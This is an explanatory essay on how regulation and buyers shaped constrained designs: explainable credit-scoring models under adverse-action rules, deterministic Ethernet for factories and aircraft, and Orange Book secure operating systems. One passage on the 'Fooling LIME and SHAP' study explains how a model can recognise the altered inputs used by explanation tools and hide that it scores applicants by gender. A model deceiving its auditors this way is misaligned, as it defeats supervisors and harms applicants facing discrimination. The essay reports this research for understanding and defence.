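In a 2022 circular, the CFPB applied the duty to machine learning. It told lenders they could not use complex algorithms if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). On 12 May 2025 the bureau withdrew that circular and a later one on the use of sample forms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Liput's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reports that a new circular restated the duty in May 2026. Liput heads a company that sells risk services to lenders, and his column alone is weak evidence that the new circular exists. But the Act and the regulation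 impose the duty with or without a circular.

The CFPB also amended Regulation B in 2026, effective 21 July. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists three changes. The bureau removed references to disparate impact, the theory that a neutral policy can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. It also narrowed the rule against discouraging applicants and restricted special programmes for disadvantaged borrowers. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, strongly objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. None of the changes removes the duty to give reasons.

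Some states are adding their own duties. Colorado has adopted AI rules that cover loan servicing and debt collection and specify when a company may decline a consumer's request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

### One applicant's scorecard

The traditional credit model is a scorecard, which gives an applicant points for each of several characteristics and adds them up. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes how model builders make one. They collect records of past accounts, traditionally including at least 1,500 that went bad, and compare what the records showed at the start with how the borrowers behaved over the next 18 to 24 months. They divide each characteristic into ranges and assign points to each range. A typical scorecard uses only eight to fifteen characteristics,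 partly because many others carry overlapping information.

The points usually come from logistic regression. If p is the probability that a borrower repays, the method assumes that

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each x describes one characteristic and each b is a weight estimated from past accounts. The terms add up, so a late payment costs the same number of points whatever else is in the applicant's record.

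Suppose a lender scales its scorecard so that every additional 20 points doubles the odds of repayment, and sets a pass mark of 130, where the odds are 20 to 1. The points below are invented. The last two columns compare the applicant with applicants who barely passed.

| Characteristic | Applicant | Points | Maximum | Points lost | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
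| Late payments in the past year | One | 35 | 75 | 40 | 58 | 23 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 92% | 10 | 60 | 50 | 24 | 14 |
| Length of credit history | 3 years | 25 | 45 | 20 | 28 | 3 |
| Recent applications for credit | One | 30 | 40 | 10 | 22 | −8 |
| Total | | 100 | 220 | 120 | 132 | 32 |

The applicant is 30 points below the pass mark, so the odds of repayment are about 7 to 1, or roughly a 12% chance of default, compared with 5% at the pass mark. Ranked by points lost against the maximum, the main reasons for refusal are the share of the credit limit in use, the late payment and the short credit history, in that order.

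The commentary instead suggests comparing the applicant's points with an average, either of all applicants or of those at or slightly above the pass mark. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results. When the applicant is compared with those who just passed, the late payment becomes the biggest reason. Recent applications drop off the list because this applicant scored better on them than that group's average. A lender that listed all four characteristics because each fell short of its maximum would be giving three reasonable reasons and one poor one.

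The scorecard also makes it easy to predict what would change the decision. Using 50% to 90% of the limit might earn 30 points, and using less than 50% might earn 60. Paying the card down to 80% would then bring the total to 120, still too low for approval, but paying it down to 40% would bring it to 150, which is enough. The lender can work this out for any applicant before approving the scorecard.

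### Why a neural network does not produce a list

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of small calculations. Each calculation takes a weighted sum and applies a nonlinear function to it, so the effect of one input can depend on all the others. This helps the network find combinations of inputs that a simple scorecard misses, but it makes the reasons for a score harder to define.

Suppose a network gives these scores, with a pass mark of 60:

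| | No late payment | One late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Low card balance | 100 | 90 |
| High card balance | 90 | 40 |

An applicant with both problems scores 40. A late payment alone takes 10 points off a clean record, but removing it from this applicant's record would add 50. A common compromise, the Shapley value, averages the points lost over every order in which the problems could appear, which gives (10 + 50) / 2 = 30. All three figures are correct answers to different questions, though in a scorecard they would be the same.

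These methods agree on which input matters more when there are only two, but they can rank the reasons differently when dozens of inputs interact. A notice has room for about four reasons, so the choice of method can change which ones it lists.

An unconstrained network can also learn relationships that make no sense. If a few past borrowers with very high balances happened to repay, the network may raise the score of similar applicants as their balances grow. A notice that names the card balance would then mislead an applicant who responds by paying it off. A scorecard's builder would normally spot the odd points in the table. According to the Federal Reserve's report, builders check whether each characteristic's relationship to repayment is reasonable before they include it.

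### The same banks' fraud detectors

In 1992, HNC Software introduced Falcon, a neural network for detecting fraudulent card payments. By the late 1990s, 16 of the world's 25 largest card issuers used it, as did most of the top 50 in the United States, according to American Banker's *Card Briefs*. But scorecards remained the standard way to decide who got a loan, although Barr (2025), a Federal Reserve governor, recalls that a predecessor mentioned AI in consumer loan underwriting in a 1997 speech.

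Regulation B generally does not count a declined card purchase as a refusal of credit, so a bank could block a suspicious payment without giving the customer written reasons.

The fraud networks gave reasons even though no law required it. *Fraud detection using predictive modeling* (Gopinathan, Biafore and colleagues, 1998), a patent that HNC filed in 1992, describes a system that estimates how much each input contributed to a score, converts the largest contributions into codes and looks up an explanation for each. According to *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection*, from FICO, the scoring company that later bought HNC, these reasons helped analysts act on the most suspicious transactions. Banks therefore had their own use for reasons, and suppliers could extract approximate ones from a neural network more than 30 years ago. An analyst could treat a rough reason as a hint and telephone the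 cardholder, but a lender that put the same reason in a refusal notice risked breaking the law.

Fraud detection also suited neural networks better than credit scoring did. Machine Learning Times reports that almost 1% of card transactions were fraudulent when a small group of banks pooled their data to train Falcon. At that rate, 150,000 transactions contain about 1,500 frauds, as many bad cases as a scorecard builder traditionally needed from several years of loans. Lenders also never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid, so they lack repayment data on the applicants for whom they most need to check the model.

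Fraud models also get feedback faster than credit models. If cardholders report most fraud within a month, a bank can check its model 24 times in the two years a lender waits for one set of repayment results. Gopinathan and colleagues used this feedback to have the system monitor its own performance and build a new model when results fell below a set level. A false fraud alarm usually leads to a telephone call and some annoyance, while a lender with a faulty model could approve two years' worth of bad loans before the damage was clear.

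Neural networks may also have had less to offer in lending than in fraud detection. In a 1997 review of credit-scoring methods, the statisticians Hand and Henley suggested that networks are most useful when people understand the data poorly. Lenders had been building scorecards from similar data for decades, so they already knew which characteristics mattered, whereas fraudsters keep changing their methods. Hand and Henley were writing in Britain, which had no equivalent of Regulation B's detailed list of reasons. This suggests that something besides the American law was holding networks back.

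The duty to explain probably kept some unconstrained networks out of American lending, because a bank's lawyers would have had to defend the accuracy of every notice. But the data, feedback and modest gains available in lending would have slowed their adoption anyway. Lending and fraud detection differ so much in these respects that comparing them cannot show how much the law added.

### What bank supervisors ask of a model

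Banking supervisors have a separate interest in models, because a bad one can lose a bank money. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on validating them. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced it on 17 April, divides validation into three parts. Reviewers assess whether the design and assumptions are sound, compare predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring the model as customers and markets change. They should have the knowledge to criticise the model, the independence to do so honestly and the standing to get it changed.

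Complexity makes this harder, and the guidance treats it as a source of risk but does not require banks to use scorecards. When a model's theory is hard to evaluate, reviewers may use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others. Banks should also understand and test the models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

This guidance cannot explain why lending and fraud detection took different paths, because it covers models used in both, and neural networks were common in fraud detection long before 2011. It is also weaker than a rule. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the 2026 version, although they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

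Generative and agentic AI are outside its scope because they are new and changing quickly, though banks still have to choose suitable controls for them. According to KPMG (2026), the supervisors plan to ask for information about how banks use such systems.

### Models that can move only one way

Suppliers found that they could keep much of a neural network's flexibility and still produce usable reasons. One method is a monotonic constraint, which ensures that a score can move only one way as an input rises. Consider a network with one hidden layer:

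score = v₁g(a₁) + v₂g(a₂) + …

Each a is a weighted sum of the inputs, and g is a curve that never slopes downwards. If an input x rises slightly, each term changes in proportion to v times the slope of g times the weight on x. If no v or weight is negative, no term can fall, so the score cannot fall either. For an input that should lower the score, such as late payments, the builder first reverses its sign.

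Decision-tree models can follow the same rule. Each tree sorts applicants with a series of yes-or-no questions, and the model adds up the results of many small trees. While building each tree, the software rejects any question that would give a worse score to the applicants with the better value, and it limits later questions so they cannot undo the ordering. In the 2010s, Equifax, one of the three national credit bureaus, patented a constrained neural network designed to produce reasons for refusals.

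The constraint fixes the direction of an effect but not its size. The small network above already satisfies it, since removing a problem never lowers the score, yet the late payment can still lower the score by 10, 30 or 50 points depending on the question. A constraint can also prevent a model from learning a real pattern. If a model must reward lower balances, it cannot learn that someone who never uses a credit card may be a slightly worse risk than someone who uses it a little.

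Additive models deal with the problem of size. They fit a separate curve to each input and add the results, so each input again has its own contribution. A scorecard is a simple additive model whose curves are steps. If two inputs interact strongly, the builder can add a term for that pair and show it separately. In the example, the extra 40 points that an applicant with both problems loses would appear as a separate reason. Both approaches need named inputs and agreement on whether a higher value of each is better or worse. A general-purpose language model reading free text has no such inputs.

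Explainable models seem to lose little accuracy, at least with ordinary credit data. A common measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues compared models on millions of American mortgages. A basic logistic model had an AUC of about 0.85, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had about 0.86. The random forest therefore ranked roughly one more pair in a hundred correctly. Chen and Ye (2022) found that additive networks with monotonic constraints were as accurate as ordinary neural networks on the credit data they tested. A Duke University team reached a similar result with an additive model in a 2018 FICO competition.

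A small improvement in ranking can still be worth a lot to a lender with millions of customers. In 2019 the CFPB published results from Upstart, an online lender, whose machine-learning model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, at average interest rates 16% lower. The company did the comparison itself. Its model also used information about education and employment, so some of the gain came from the extra data.

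### Explanations worked out afterwards

A lender can also leave the network unconstrained and use a second program to explain its decisions. Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, change an applicant's details many times and record how the score changes. LIME fits a simple model to the results, and SHAP uses them to estimate Shapley values. The explanation is an approximation, so it can be wrong even when the network's prediction is right.

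Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that someone can deliberately deceive these two tools, which explain a model's decisions by testing it on altered applications. The altered applications often combine details that no real person has, so the researchers built a model that recognised them and did not use gender to score them. On a German set of loan records, the model scored real applicants by their gender, but the tools often identified an unrelated input as the main factor. This was an attack rather than ordinary use, but a supervisor who relied on such an explanation could miss illegal discrimination.

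Explanation methods also have problems in ordinary use. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared several and found that they often disagreed about which inputs mattered most. The same year, the research group FinRegLab worked with Stanford University researchers to test commercial and open-source tools on lending models. In one check, they changed the inputs a tool had named to see whether the predicted risk fell. Some tools reliably found inputs that mattered to a refusal, but quality varied and no tool was best at everything. These results are more encouraging than the attack suggests, although a lender would have to test a tool on its own model before relying on it for refusal notices.

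### Whether the law or the lenders did the steering

Lenders buy credit scoring models, but the reasons for a decision go to the applicant. Congress added the duty to give those reasons in 1976, so what lenders have bought since then is poor evidence of what they wanted.

According to the Federal Reserve, large shops and finance companies began using scorecards in the late 1950s. They wanted consistent decisions, since two loan officers could weigh the same facts differently. They also wanted low costs, and scoring a few million applications costs little more than scoring a few hundred. These advantages explain why scorecards replaced many loan officers' decisions, but not why lenders kept using them instead of neural networks, which are also consistent and cheap to run.

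That later contest took place under the law, and the older design also benefited from compatibility. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders, recommended standard credit scores for the mortgages they bought. A lender with a better private model still had to use the score its buyers recognised.

The law most clearly affected the design of newer models. Equifax had little incentive to restrict its network in that way except to give acceptable reasons for refusals. Fraud analysts also wanted reasons, but they accepted estimates from an unconstrained network. This suggests that lenders would have asked for some explanation without the law, but probably not one so accurate that it required a different architecture.

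The recent loosening of federal guidance could provide better evidence of whether banks themselves value constrained models. If they keep buying such models for decisions that need no refusal notice, such as which overdue customers to call first, they presumably do. For refusals, Regulation B still requires accurate reasons but does not prescribe a model design, so a supplier can comply with a scorecard, an additive model or a constrained network.

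## Factory and aircraft networks: guaranteed timing against Ethernet

Ethernet began as a cheap office network that could not guarantee when a message would arrive. In the 1980s General Motors and other large manufacturers backed a rival, token bus, that could. Token bus lost, and factory and aircraft engineers later got guaranteed timing by adding rules to Ethernet, much as suppliers made neural networks acceptable to lenders by restricting what the networks could learn.

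### Why a message could wait on early Ethernet

Early Ethernet connected all its computers to one cable. *Ethernet* (1976) describes the version Metcalfe and Boggs built at Xerox, with 100 computers on a kilometre of cable. No central device decided whose turn it was. A computer waited until the cable was quiet and then sent a packet, a short block of data with an address. If two computers started at almost the same moment, their signals collided and became unreadable. Both stopped, waited a random time and tried again.

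Metcalfe and Boggs chose not to guarantee the delivery of any single packet, because this kept the network cheap and still reliable on average. If a packet went missing, the programs at either end had to notice and resend it. This suited offices, where a document can reach the printer a tenth of a second late without harm, but a late signal to stop a conveyor is more serious.

The later commercial version carried 10 million bits a second (10 Mbit/s). Its waiting times were multiples of 51.2 microseconds, which University of Auckland lecture notes give as the time to send the shortest permitted packet. After a first collision, each computer waited zero or one of these units, so two computers had a one-in-two chance of colliding again. After a second collision they picked from four waiting times, and after a third from eight. The chance of three more collisions in a row was therefore 1/2 ×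 1/4 × 1/8, or 1 in 64. Long delays were rare, but *Packet-Voice Communication on an Ethernet Local Computer Network* (1982), a Xerox paper, notes that the delay could be arbitrarily large even on a lightly loaded network.

The method could also favour one computer for a while. Suppose computers A and B collide, A goes first, and A has another packet ready. When they collide again, A picks from two waiting times because its packet is new, but B picks from four. Of the eight possible combinations, A goes first in five, B goes first in one, and they collide again in two. Researchers named this the capture effect in 1994. In *Retrospective on “Measured Capacity of an Ethernet”*, Mogul and Kantarjiev (2019) think they may have seen it in their own 1988 experiments without recognising it.

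Those experiments also showed that many people were wrong to believe Ethernet could use only 37% of its capacity. Rival suppliers' marketing may have helped spread that belief. Mogul, Kantarjiev and their colleague Boggs connected 24 computers to a 10 Mbit/s Ethernet and found that it worked well even under heavy load. But good average performance did not help engineers who needed a limit on the delay of every message.

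### How a token limits the wait

On a token-passing network, computers take turns sending. Only the computer holding a short message called the token may send. It sends for a limited time, then passes the token to the next computer in a fixed order. On a token bus, the computers share a cable, as on early Ethernet, but pass the token in a loop, with the last computer returning it to the first.

Suppose there are N computers, each may keep the token for at most H milliseconds, and each pass takes P milliseconds. A computer that has just given up the token gets it back after at most

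(N − 1)H + NP

With five computers, a limit of 2 ms each and 0.1 ms per pass, the longest wait is 4 × 2 + 5 × 0.1 = 8.5 ms. With 50 computers it is 103 ms.

The guarantee adds delay when the network is quiet. Even if no other computer has anything to send, a computer on the five-station network may wait 0.5 ms for the token, and one on the larger network may wait 5 ms. On a quiet Ethernet, it could start sending immediately.

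The formula also assumes that nothing goes wrong. If a computer fails while holding the token, the others must detect the loss and create a new one, which takes extra time. A computer with more data than it can send in one turn must wait another round for the rest. The token-bus standard reduces this problem by letting each computer send its most urgent messages first (National Bureau of Standards, 1984).

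### General Motors and its allies

GM bought equipment from more than 100 suppliers, according to History of Computer Communications' *Autofact Trade Show*, and much of it could not exchange data without expensive adapters. In 1980 GM set up a group to study how automation could help it compete with manufacturers in lower-wage countries. History of Computer Communications' *ISO/OSI (Open Systems Interconnection)* dates the first version of the resulting Manufacturing Automation Protocol (MAP) to 1982, 14 years after GM's transmission division asked for a programmable controller.

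MAP was designed mainly to let machines from different makers work together, and guaranteed timing was only one part of it. The protocol covered everything from the cable to the software for exchanging files. Much of the software followed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), an international plan for making computers compatible.

The timing requirement affected the choice of network. IEEE Computer Magazine recounts that GM and Boeing wanted assured delivery with Ethernet's flexible cable layout, while IBM wanted a ring, and that the standards committee was deadlocked. The committee went on to approve several designs, including Ethernet in June 1983 and token bus in September 1984. GM had already chosen token bus by the middle of 1983. Boeing started a companion project for offices, the Technical and Office Protocol (TOP), and chose Ethernet for it. *Fieldbus Technology in Industrial Automation*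 (Thomesse, 2005) describes the difference between the two choices as whether the network's delay was bounded, as it was for token bus but not for Ethernet. The manufacturers thus asked for guaranteed timing in the factory but not in the office.

Few buyers have organised on this scale. Representatives of 36 companies attended the first MAP users' meeting in March 1984, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Emergence of Technological Order*. That July, seven suppliers, including IBM and DEC, connected their equipment at a trade show. In 1988 GM, Boeing, TRW, John Deere and a group that included the US Air Force sponsored stands at a Baltimore show with 50 suppliers.

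Suppliers found token bus difficult to build. *Concord Data Systems*, from History of Computer Communications, describes a small company that had helped write the standard and provided the connections for GM's 1984 demonstration. Its engineers struggled with the radio-frequency modem that put data on the cable, and they had to write some of the OSI software themselves because nobody sold it. GM then asked for 10 Mbit/s, but Concord had designed its products for 5. In 1985 GM chose a rival, Industrial Networks Inc., which had spent $25 million by the end of that year and expected to spend another $25 million. Concord's failed attempt to put its design on custom chips cost $12 million.

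The organisers of the Baltimore show had promised working products for sale, but visitors saw mostly prototypes. *Enterprise Network Event (OSI)*, from History of Computer Communications, reports that few factories had installed MAP and that performance tests were still two or three years away. By the end of 1988, nobody had deployed Mini-MAP, a simpler and faster version. Sun Microsystems announced a token-bus product at the show. Lyon (2026) does not know whether Sun ever sold one, but remembers in *Quantifying OSI*, a mailing-list message, that the product got the company past "the dreaded corporate check-lists". This is one person's memory after 38 years, but it suggests that some large customers required suppliers to offer MAP but did not buy the equipment.

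### Why token bus lost

Price and volume best explain Ethernet's success. It had a standard 15 months before token bus, and offices were buying personal computers that needed connecting. A supplier that spends $25 million on development has to recover $2,500 per connection if it sells 10,000, but only $25 if it sells a million. Token bus depended on factories, a much smaller market, and its modems made each connection more complicated. *Time-Sensitive Networking for Industrial Automation*, from IEEE 802, the committee responsible for the Ethernet standard, also attributes Ethernet's success to economies of scale and to the many engineers who understood it.

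MAP's changing specification made the problem worse. The move from 5 to 10 Mbit/s hurt the supplier that was furthest ahead. Engineer on Disk's lecture notes, *Manufacturing Automation Protocol (MAP)*, attribute later delays to changes between versions 2.1 and 3.0. A plant manager who expects a new version has good reason to wait, which keeps sales low and prices high. GM's coalition was therefore partly responsible for the small market.

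Switches removed collisions from Ethernet, but they spread in the 1990s, too late to explain the failure of MAP, which was already in trouble in 1988. They later made Ethernet suitable for jobs that had previously needed another network.

MAP is also an imperfect test of demand for guaranteed timing, because GM had tied token bus to the OSI software. TOP, which used much of the same software on Ethernet, also faded. The trade publication Linear Motion Tips reports that suppliers who joined MAP were often more interested in protecting their market shares than in a common standard.

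A guaranteed maximum delay was useful only if it was short enough. In Rosenthal's *Workshop on Factory Communications* (1987), the Swiss engineers Decotignie and Pleinevaux explain that control loops needed responses in under 1 ms and alarms in about 10 ms. The 103 ms wait on the 50-computer network would have been too long for either. In their own network for a machine tool, one controller polled each device in turn. Each exchange took 0.77 ms, so a round of 20 devices took 15.4 ms, within their limit of 20 ms.

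A fieldbus is a network that connects sensors and motors to a controller. Several European groups began developing fieldbuses in the early 1980s, and factories bought them in large numbers. Factories therefore did want predictable timing, but for years they got it from these specialised networks while Ethernet became dominant in offices.

### A virtual link on an airliner

A switch gives each computer its own cable, with separate wires for sending and receiving, so packets no longer collide. But packets can still be late, because they queue in the switch when several computers send to the same destination at once. If too many arrive, the switch runs out of memory and loses some. Lee, Rachlin and Scandura (2005) warn about such losses in *Safety and Certification Approaches for Ethernet-Based Aviation Databuses*, a report for the FAA. To guarantee timing, engineers also have to limit what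 each computer may send.

Aircraft makers had good reasons to take this trouble. The standard airliner connection, ARINC 429, allowed only one sender on each pair of wires and carried at most 0.1 Mbit/s. According to *The Evolution of Avionics Networks* (Fuchs, 2012), it also needed expensive custom hardware. Once manufacturers had combined many functions on shared, partitioned computers, those computers had to exchange far more data with the rest of the aircraft. Lee and colleagues list Ethernet's attractions as high capacity, fewer wires and low cost. Predictability is not on their list, but flight-critical equipment could not use Ethernet without it.

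Avionics Full-Duplex Switched Ethernet (AFDX) was the solution. Oishi (2008), in *Deterministic Ethernet for Avionics*, explains that it divides traffic into virtual links, each with one sender and one or more receivers. Engineers set a maximum frame size (a frame is an Ethernet packet) and a minimum time between frames for each link. A link limited to one 1,518-byte frame every 4 ms uses at most about 3 Mbit/s (1,518 × 8 bits / 0.004 s).

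These limits make it possible to calculate the longest delay. Suppose ten computers each have one such link to the same cockpit display, and every cable carries 100 Mbit/s. A full frame takes 0.12 ms to send. In the worst case, all ten frames reach the switch at once, and the last waits 1.09 ms for the other nine. Each of the two cables it crosses adds 0.12 ms, so the total is about 1.34 ms, plus a small allowance for the switch itself. The queue empties long before any computer may send another frame, so it cannot keep growing. If a program has new data just after its link has sent a frame, the data may also wait up to 4 ms at the sender, for a total of about 5.3 ms.

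The calculation would not hold if a faulty computer could exceed its limits. Each sender's network interface therefore spaces out the frames, and the switch checks the spacing and discards any excess frames. AFDX also sends every frame over two separate networks, and the receiver keeps the first valid copy.

The Airbus A380 and the Boeing 787 both use AFDX. On the A380 it connects about 120 pieces of equipment and saves an estimated 100 kg, mostly in wiring. But engineers have to plan every link in advance, and adding a device may require new calculations for the links that share its path. As with the fixed schedules on aircraft computers, certification was probably a stronger reason for accepting this work than the airlines' preferences.

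### Ethernet returns to the factory

Factory suppliers added their own timing rules to Ethernet, which again left customers with several incompatible networks. An engineer at the chipmaker NXP, quoted by IEEE 802, attributes this to the lack of a standard way to guarantee timing. GM eventually bought one of these networks, a deterministic version of Ethernet called FL-net, for its first large industrial Ethernet installation. It connected several hundred machine controllers at an engine plant in Tonawanda, New York. GM chose FL-net mainly for compatibility, because many of the machine tools came from Asia with it already built in, according to Drives & Controls' *GM opts for FL-net in Ethernet-linked factory*.

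Industrial Ethernet's share of new factory connections rose from 34% in 2015 to 76% in 2025 and 79% in 2026, according to *Industrial network market shares report 2026* (Jansson, 2026), written for the equipment supplier HMS Networks. By 2026, fieldbuses had fallen to 14%, and wireless made up the rest. Three versions of Ethernet, PROFINET, EtherNet/IP and EtherCAT, accounted for roughly three-quarters of the new wired connections that year. Buyers who wanted guaranteed timing had not determined the base technology, but they could now get that timing through restrictions on a cheap, general-purpose network. The figures do not show how many buyers wanted it, because they also include versions of Ethernet that do not reserve time for urgent messages.

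Time-Sensitive Networking (TSN), a set of additions to the Ethernet standards, is an attempt to replace the suppliers' separate rules with common ones. One of the additions works much like the timetable on the Boeing 777. All the switches keep synchronised clocks and reserve regular periods for urgent messages. If the first 0.2 ms of every millisecond is reserved for machine control, a switch on a 100 Mbit/s network must not start a full-size ordinary frame in the last 0.12 ms before that period, because the frame would not finish in time. That leaves at least 0.68 ms of each millisecond for ordinary traffic, such as maintenance data or video, on the same cable. On a network ten times as fast, the 0.12 ms gap shrinks to 0.012 ms.

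The TSN standards offer many options, so two products can both follow them and still not work together. An industrial profile, which specifies the options a factory network should use, took almost eight years to go from first draft to approval. IEEE 802.1's *IEC/IEEE 60802 TSN Profile for Industrial Automation* lists the first draft in July 2018 and approval on 20 March 2026. The standard, IEC/IEEE's *Time-sensitive networking profile for industrial automation* (2026), came out in June. IEEE 802.1 also lists an aerospace profile as a project.

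Some factories installed TSN before the profile was ready. Electronic Design's *Where is Time-Sensitive Networking Headed in 2026?* (2026), which presents an industry association's view, reports TSN installations at more than 100 companies. The organisation behind PROFINET now refers to the profile in its specification. But in July 2026 the industry was still developing a common test plan to check that products from different suppliers follow the profile, so customers did not yet have the proof of compatibility that GM's coalition had wanted in the 1980s.

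## Secure operating systems: verified designs the US government requested and seldom bought

In the 1980s the US Defense Department hoped to get secure computers from the commercial market, much as factories eventually got guaranteed timing by adding rules to a cheap commercial network. It published criteria for operating systems, the basic software that controls a computer and shares it among programs, and expected suppliers to build products that met them. The strictest criteria required a mathematical proof about the design. A few suppliers built such systems, but government agencies bought very few.

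### Secrets on a shared computer

In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use one computer at once from separate terminals. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes a 1967 conference where Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) warned that designers had to treat every user's program as hostile. He thought a properly designed system would cost at most about 10% more than a minimally acceptable one.

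The military had practical reasons to want secure operating systems. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives the example of the Air Force's airlift command, whose flights were mostly unclassified but occasionally secret. The command wanted to handle both kinds of flight on the same computers, which people without security clearance would also use.

Existing operating systems were not secure enough. Teams that tried to break into them for the government always succeeded. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that repairs often made the systems easier to break into, because they introduced new faults. He worked for a company that ran such tests and later became chief scientist of the government's evaluation centre.

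Sites could work without a secure operating system. According to Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, some bought separate computers for highly classified work, while others used one machine for different security levels at different times. In 1972 a panel under the consultant James Anderson estimated that the lack of a secure shared computer cost the Air Force $100 million a year.

The panel recommended building a security kernel, a small core of the operating system that checks every attempt to read or change data. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel compares the program's clearance with the file's label and grants or refuses access. No program may bypass or tamper with the kernel, and it must be small enough for engineers to analyse completely. An early demonstration kernel had about 1,000 instructions. The rest of the operating system runs outside the kernel, so a mistake in,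 say, the text editor cannot expose a secret file.

### Two rules and the ways around them

The kernel also needed an exact definition of security. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a government-funded research organisation, supplied one in the early 1970s. Under its two main rules, a program may not read data above its own level, and a program that can read data at one level may not write to a lower level.

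The second rule guards against Trojan horses, programs that secretly do something harmful alongside their normal job. Suppose an officer with Top Secret clearance uses a text editor that a spy has altered. The editor can read Top Secret files because the officer can. It could then copy them into an unclassified file for the spy to collect, but under the second rule the kernel blocks the copy. A buyer could therefore tell in advance what a program could not do, even if nobody had inspected it.

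Real systems needed exceptions to these rules. The program that manages a shared printer has to read Top Secret documents and also send unclassified ones to the unclassified queue, which breaks the second rule. Designers exempted such programs from the rule and then had to show separately that they never mixed Top Secret and unclassified documents.

Information could also leak without breaking either rule. Many computers stop one user from changing a file while another is reading it. A Trojan horse with access to secrets could open an unclassified file to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0, and an accomplice could read the signals by repeatedly trying to write to the file. At ten signals a second, leaking a page of 2,000 characters, each of 8 bits, would take about 27 minutes. Engineers could slow these "covert channels", but removing them all would have made the computer too slow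 for its legitimate users.

### From D to A1

The Defense Department published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, called the Orange Book because of its cover, on 15 August 1983. A centre at the NSA evaluated products against it free of charge and listed the results. Schaefer, who helped write the criteria, says the authors chose a single ladder of classes because purchasing officers knew how to specify a purchase but not how to compare security designs.

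The table shows what each class added and what had passed by 1990, according to Lipner.

| Class | Main addition | Passed by 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None (for products that failed the other classes) | – |
| C1 | Users log in and can restrict access to their files | 1 product |
| C2 | The system records each user's actions | 12 evaluations, some of the same product |
| B1 | Security labels and the two rules, for part of the system | 3 products |
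| B2 | The rules cover the whole system, and the supplier looks for covert channels | 2 products |
| B3 | Code that matters to security is separate from the rest | None |
| A1 | A formal proof that the design follows the security model | 1 product |

An A1 system did much the same as a B3 system, but its supplier had to provide more assurance. The supplier wrote a precise specification of the system's security functions and used an approved software tool to help show that the specification was consistent with the security model. The proof did not extend to the program itself. For example, a specification might allow a program to read a file only if the program's level is at least as high as the file's. If a programmer accidentally reverses the comparison, programs will be able to read files above their level, but the proof about the specification will still be valid.

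The Orange Book required proof only of the design because proving code took too long. On one successful project, specialists verified two to six lines of code per working day. At that rate, with 230 working days a year, a kernel of 50,000 lines would take one specialist between 36 and 109 years, and probably fewer than 200 people had the necessary skills. Early drafts included a class A2 for proved code, but the final version omitted it because the technology did not exist.

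Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had built a leading tool for automated proofs, called the result a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, disagreed. He argued that proving the code was pointless if the specification was wrong, and that a supplier would have released three or four new versions by the time anyone had proved a whole system.

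Experience at the System Development Corporation gave Boyer and Moore some support. Mathematicians there wrote the specification while programmers wrote the code. The programmers finished first, so the mathematicians ended up deriving the specification from the code. On a later project, a set of network security devices called Blacker, the company had the mathematicians check the code as well. Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation.

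### The market the department expected

In the late 1970s, the Pentagon official Stephen Walker helped shift the Defense Department's strategy. It had been paying contractors to develop secure systems, but he wanted the computer industry to build security into the products it sold to everyone. The department would publish criteria, and suppliers would have their existing systems evaluated at C2. They would then add security labels to reach B1, which staff at the evaluation centre nicknamed "mandatory access control training wheels", and move on to the higher classes as customers demanded more.

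Few suppliers got past the lower classes. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, both from Honeywell, had passed at B2 or above. Multics passed at B2 and the Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP) at A1. The only other product rated B2 was for local networks.

A draft of the Orange Book had named IBM's security product RACF as a candidate for C2, but even that class proved too demanding, and RACF received only C1. Lipner says it fell short because IBM had left out a check that new files contained no data from deleted ones, since the check would have slowed the computer too much. Schaefer instead blames the activity log, which IBM let customers turn off to improve performance. In both accounts, IBM thought its customers cared more about speed than security.

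In 1987 the government adopted a less ambitious policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", which required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. The number of evaluated products grew markedly. Most suppliers had their standard operating systems evaluated, so a government customer could hardly buy an unevaluated one.

This was a success for the government as a buyer, although Lipner is unsure whether suppliers would have added the same protections anyway. C2 mostly required features that suppliers could add to an existing design, such as logins and activity records, while B3 and A1 usually required a new architecture. A C2 rating was also fairly limited. In 1996 the rating for Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to computers with no network connection and disabled floppy drives.

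### Digital's VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation began planning an A1 system for its VAX computers in 1981, and its engineers tried to make the system compatible with customers' existing programs. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* (Karger, Zurko and colleagues, 1990) explains that a conventional kernel would have needed a new version of VMS, Digital's main operating system, to run on top of it. That version would have cost about as much to develop as VMS itself, and Digital would have had to update it whenever VMS changed. The engineers considered this too expensive for the "limited market" they expected.

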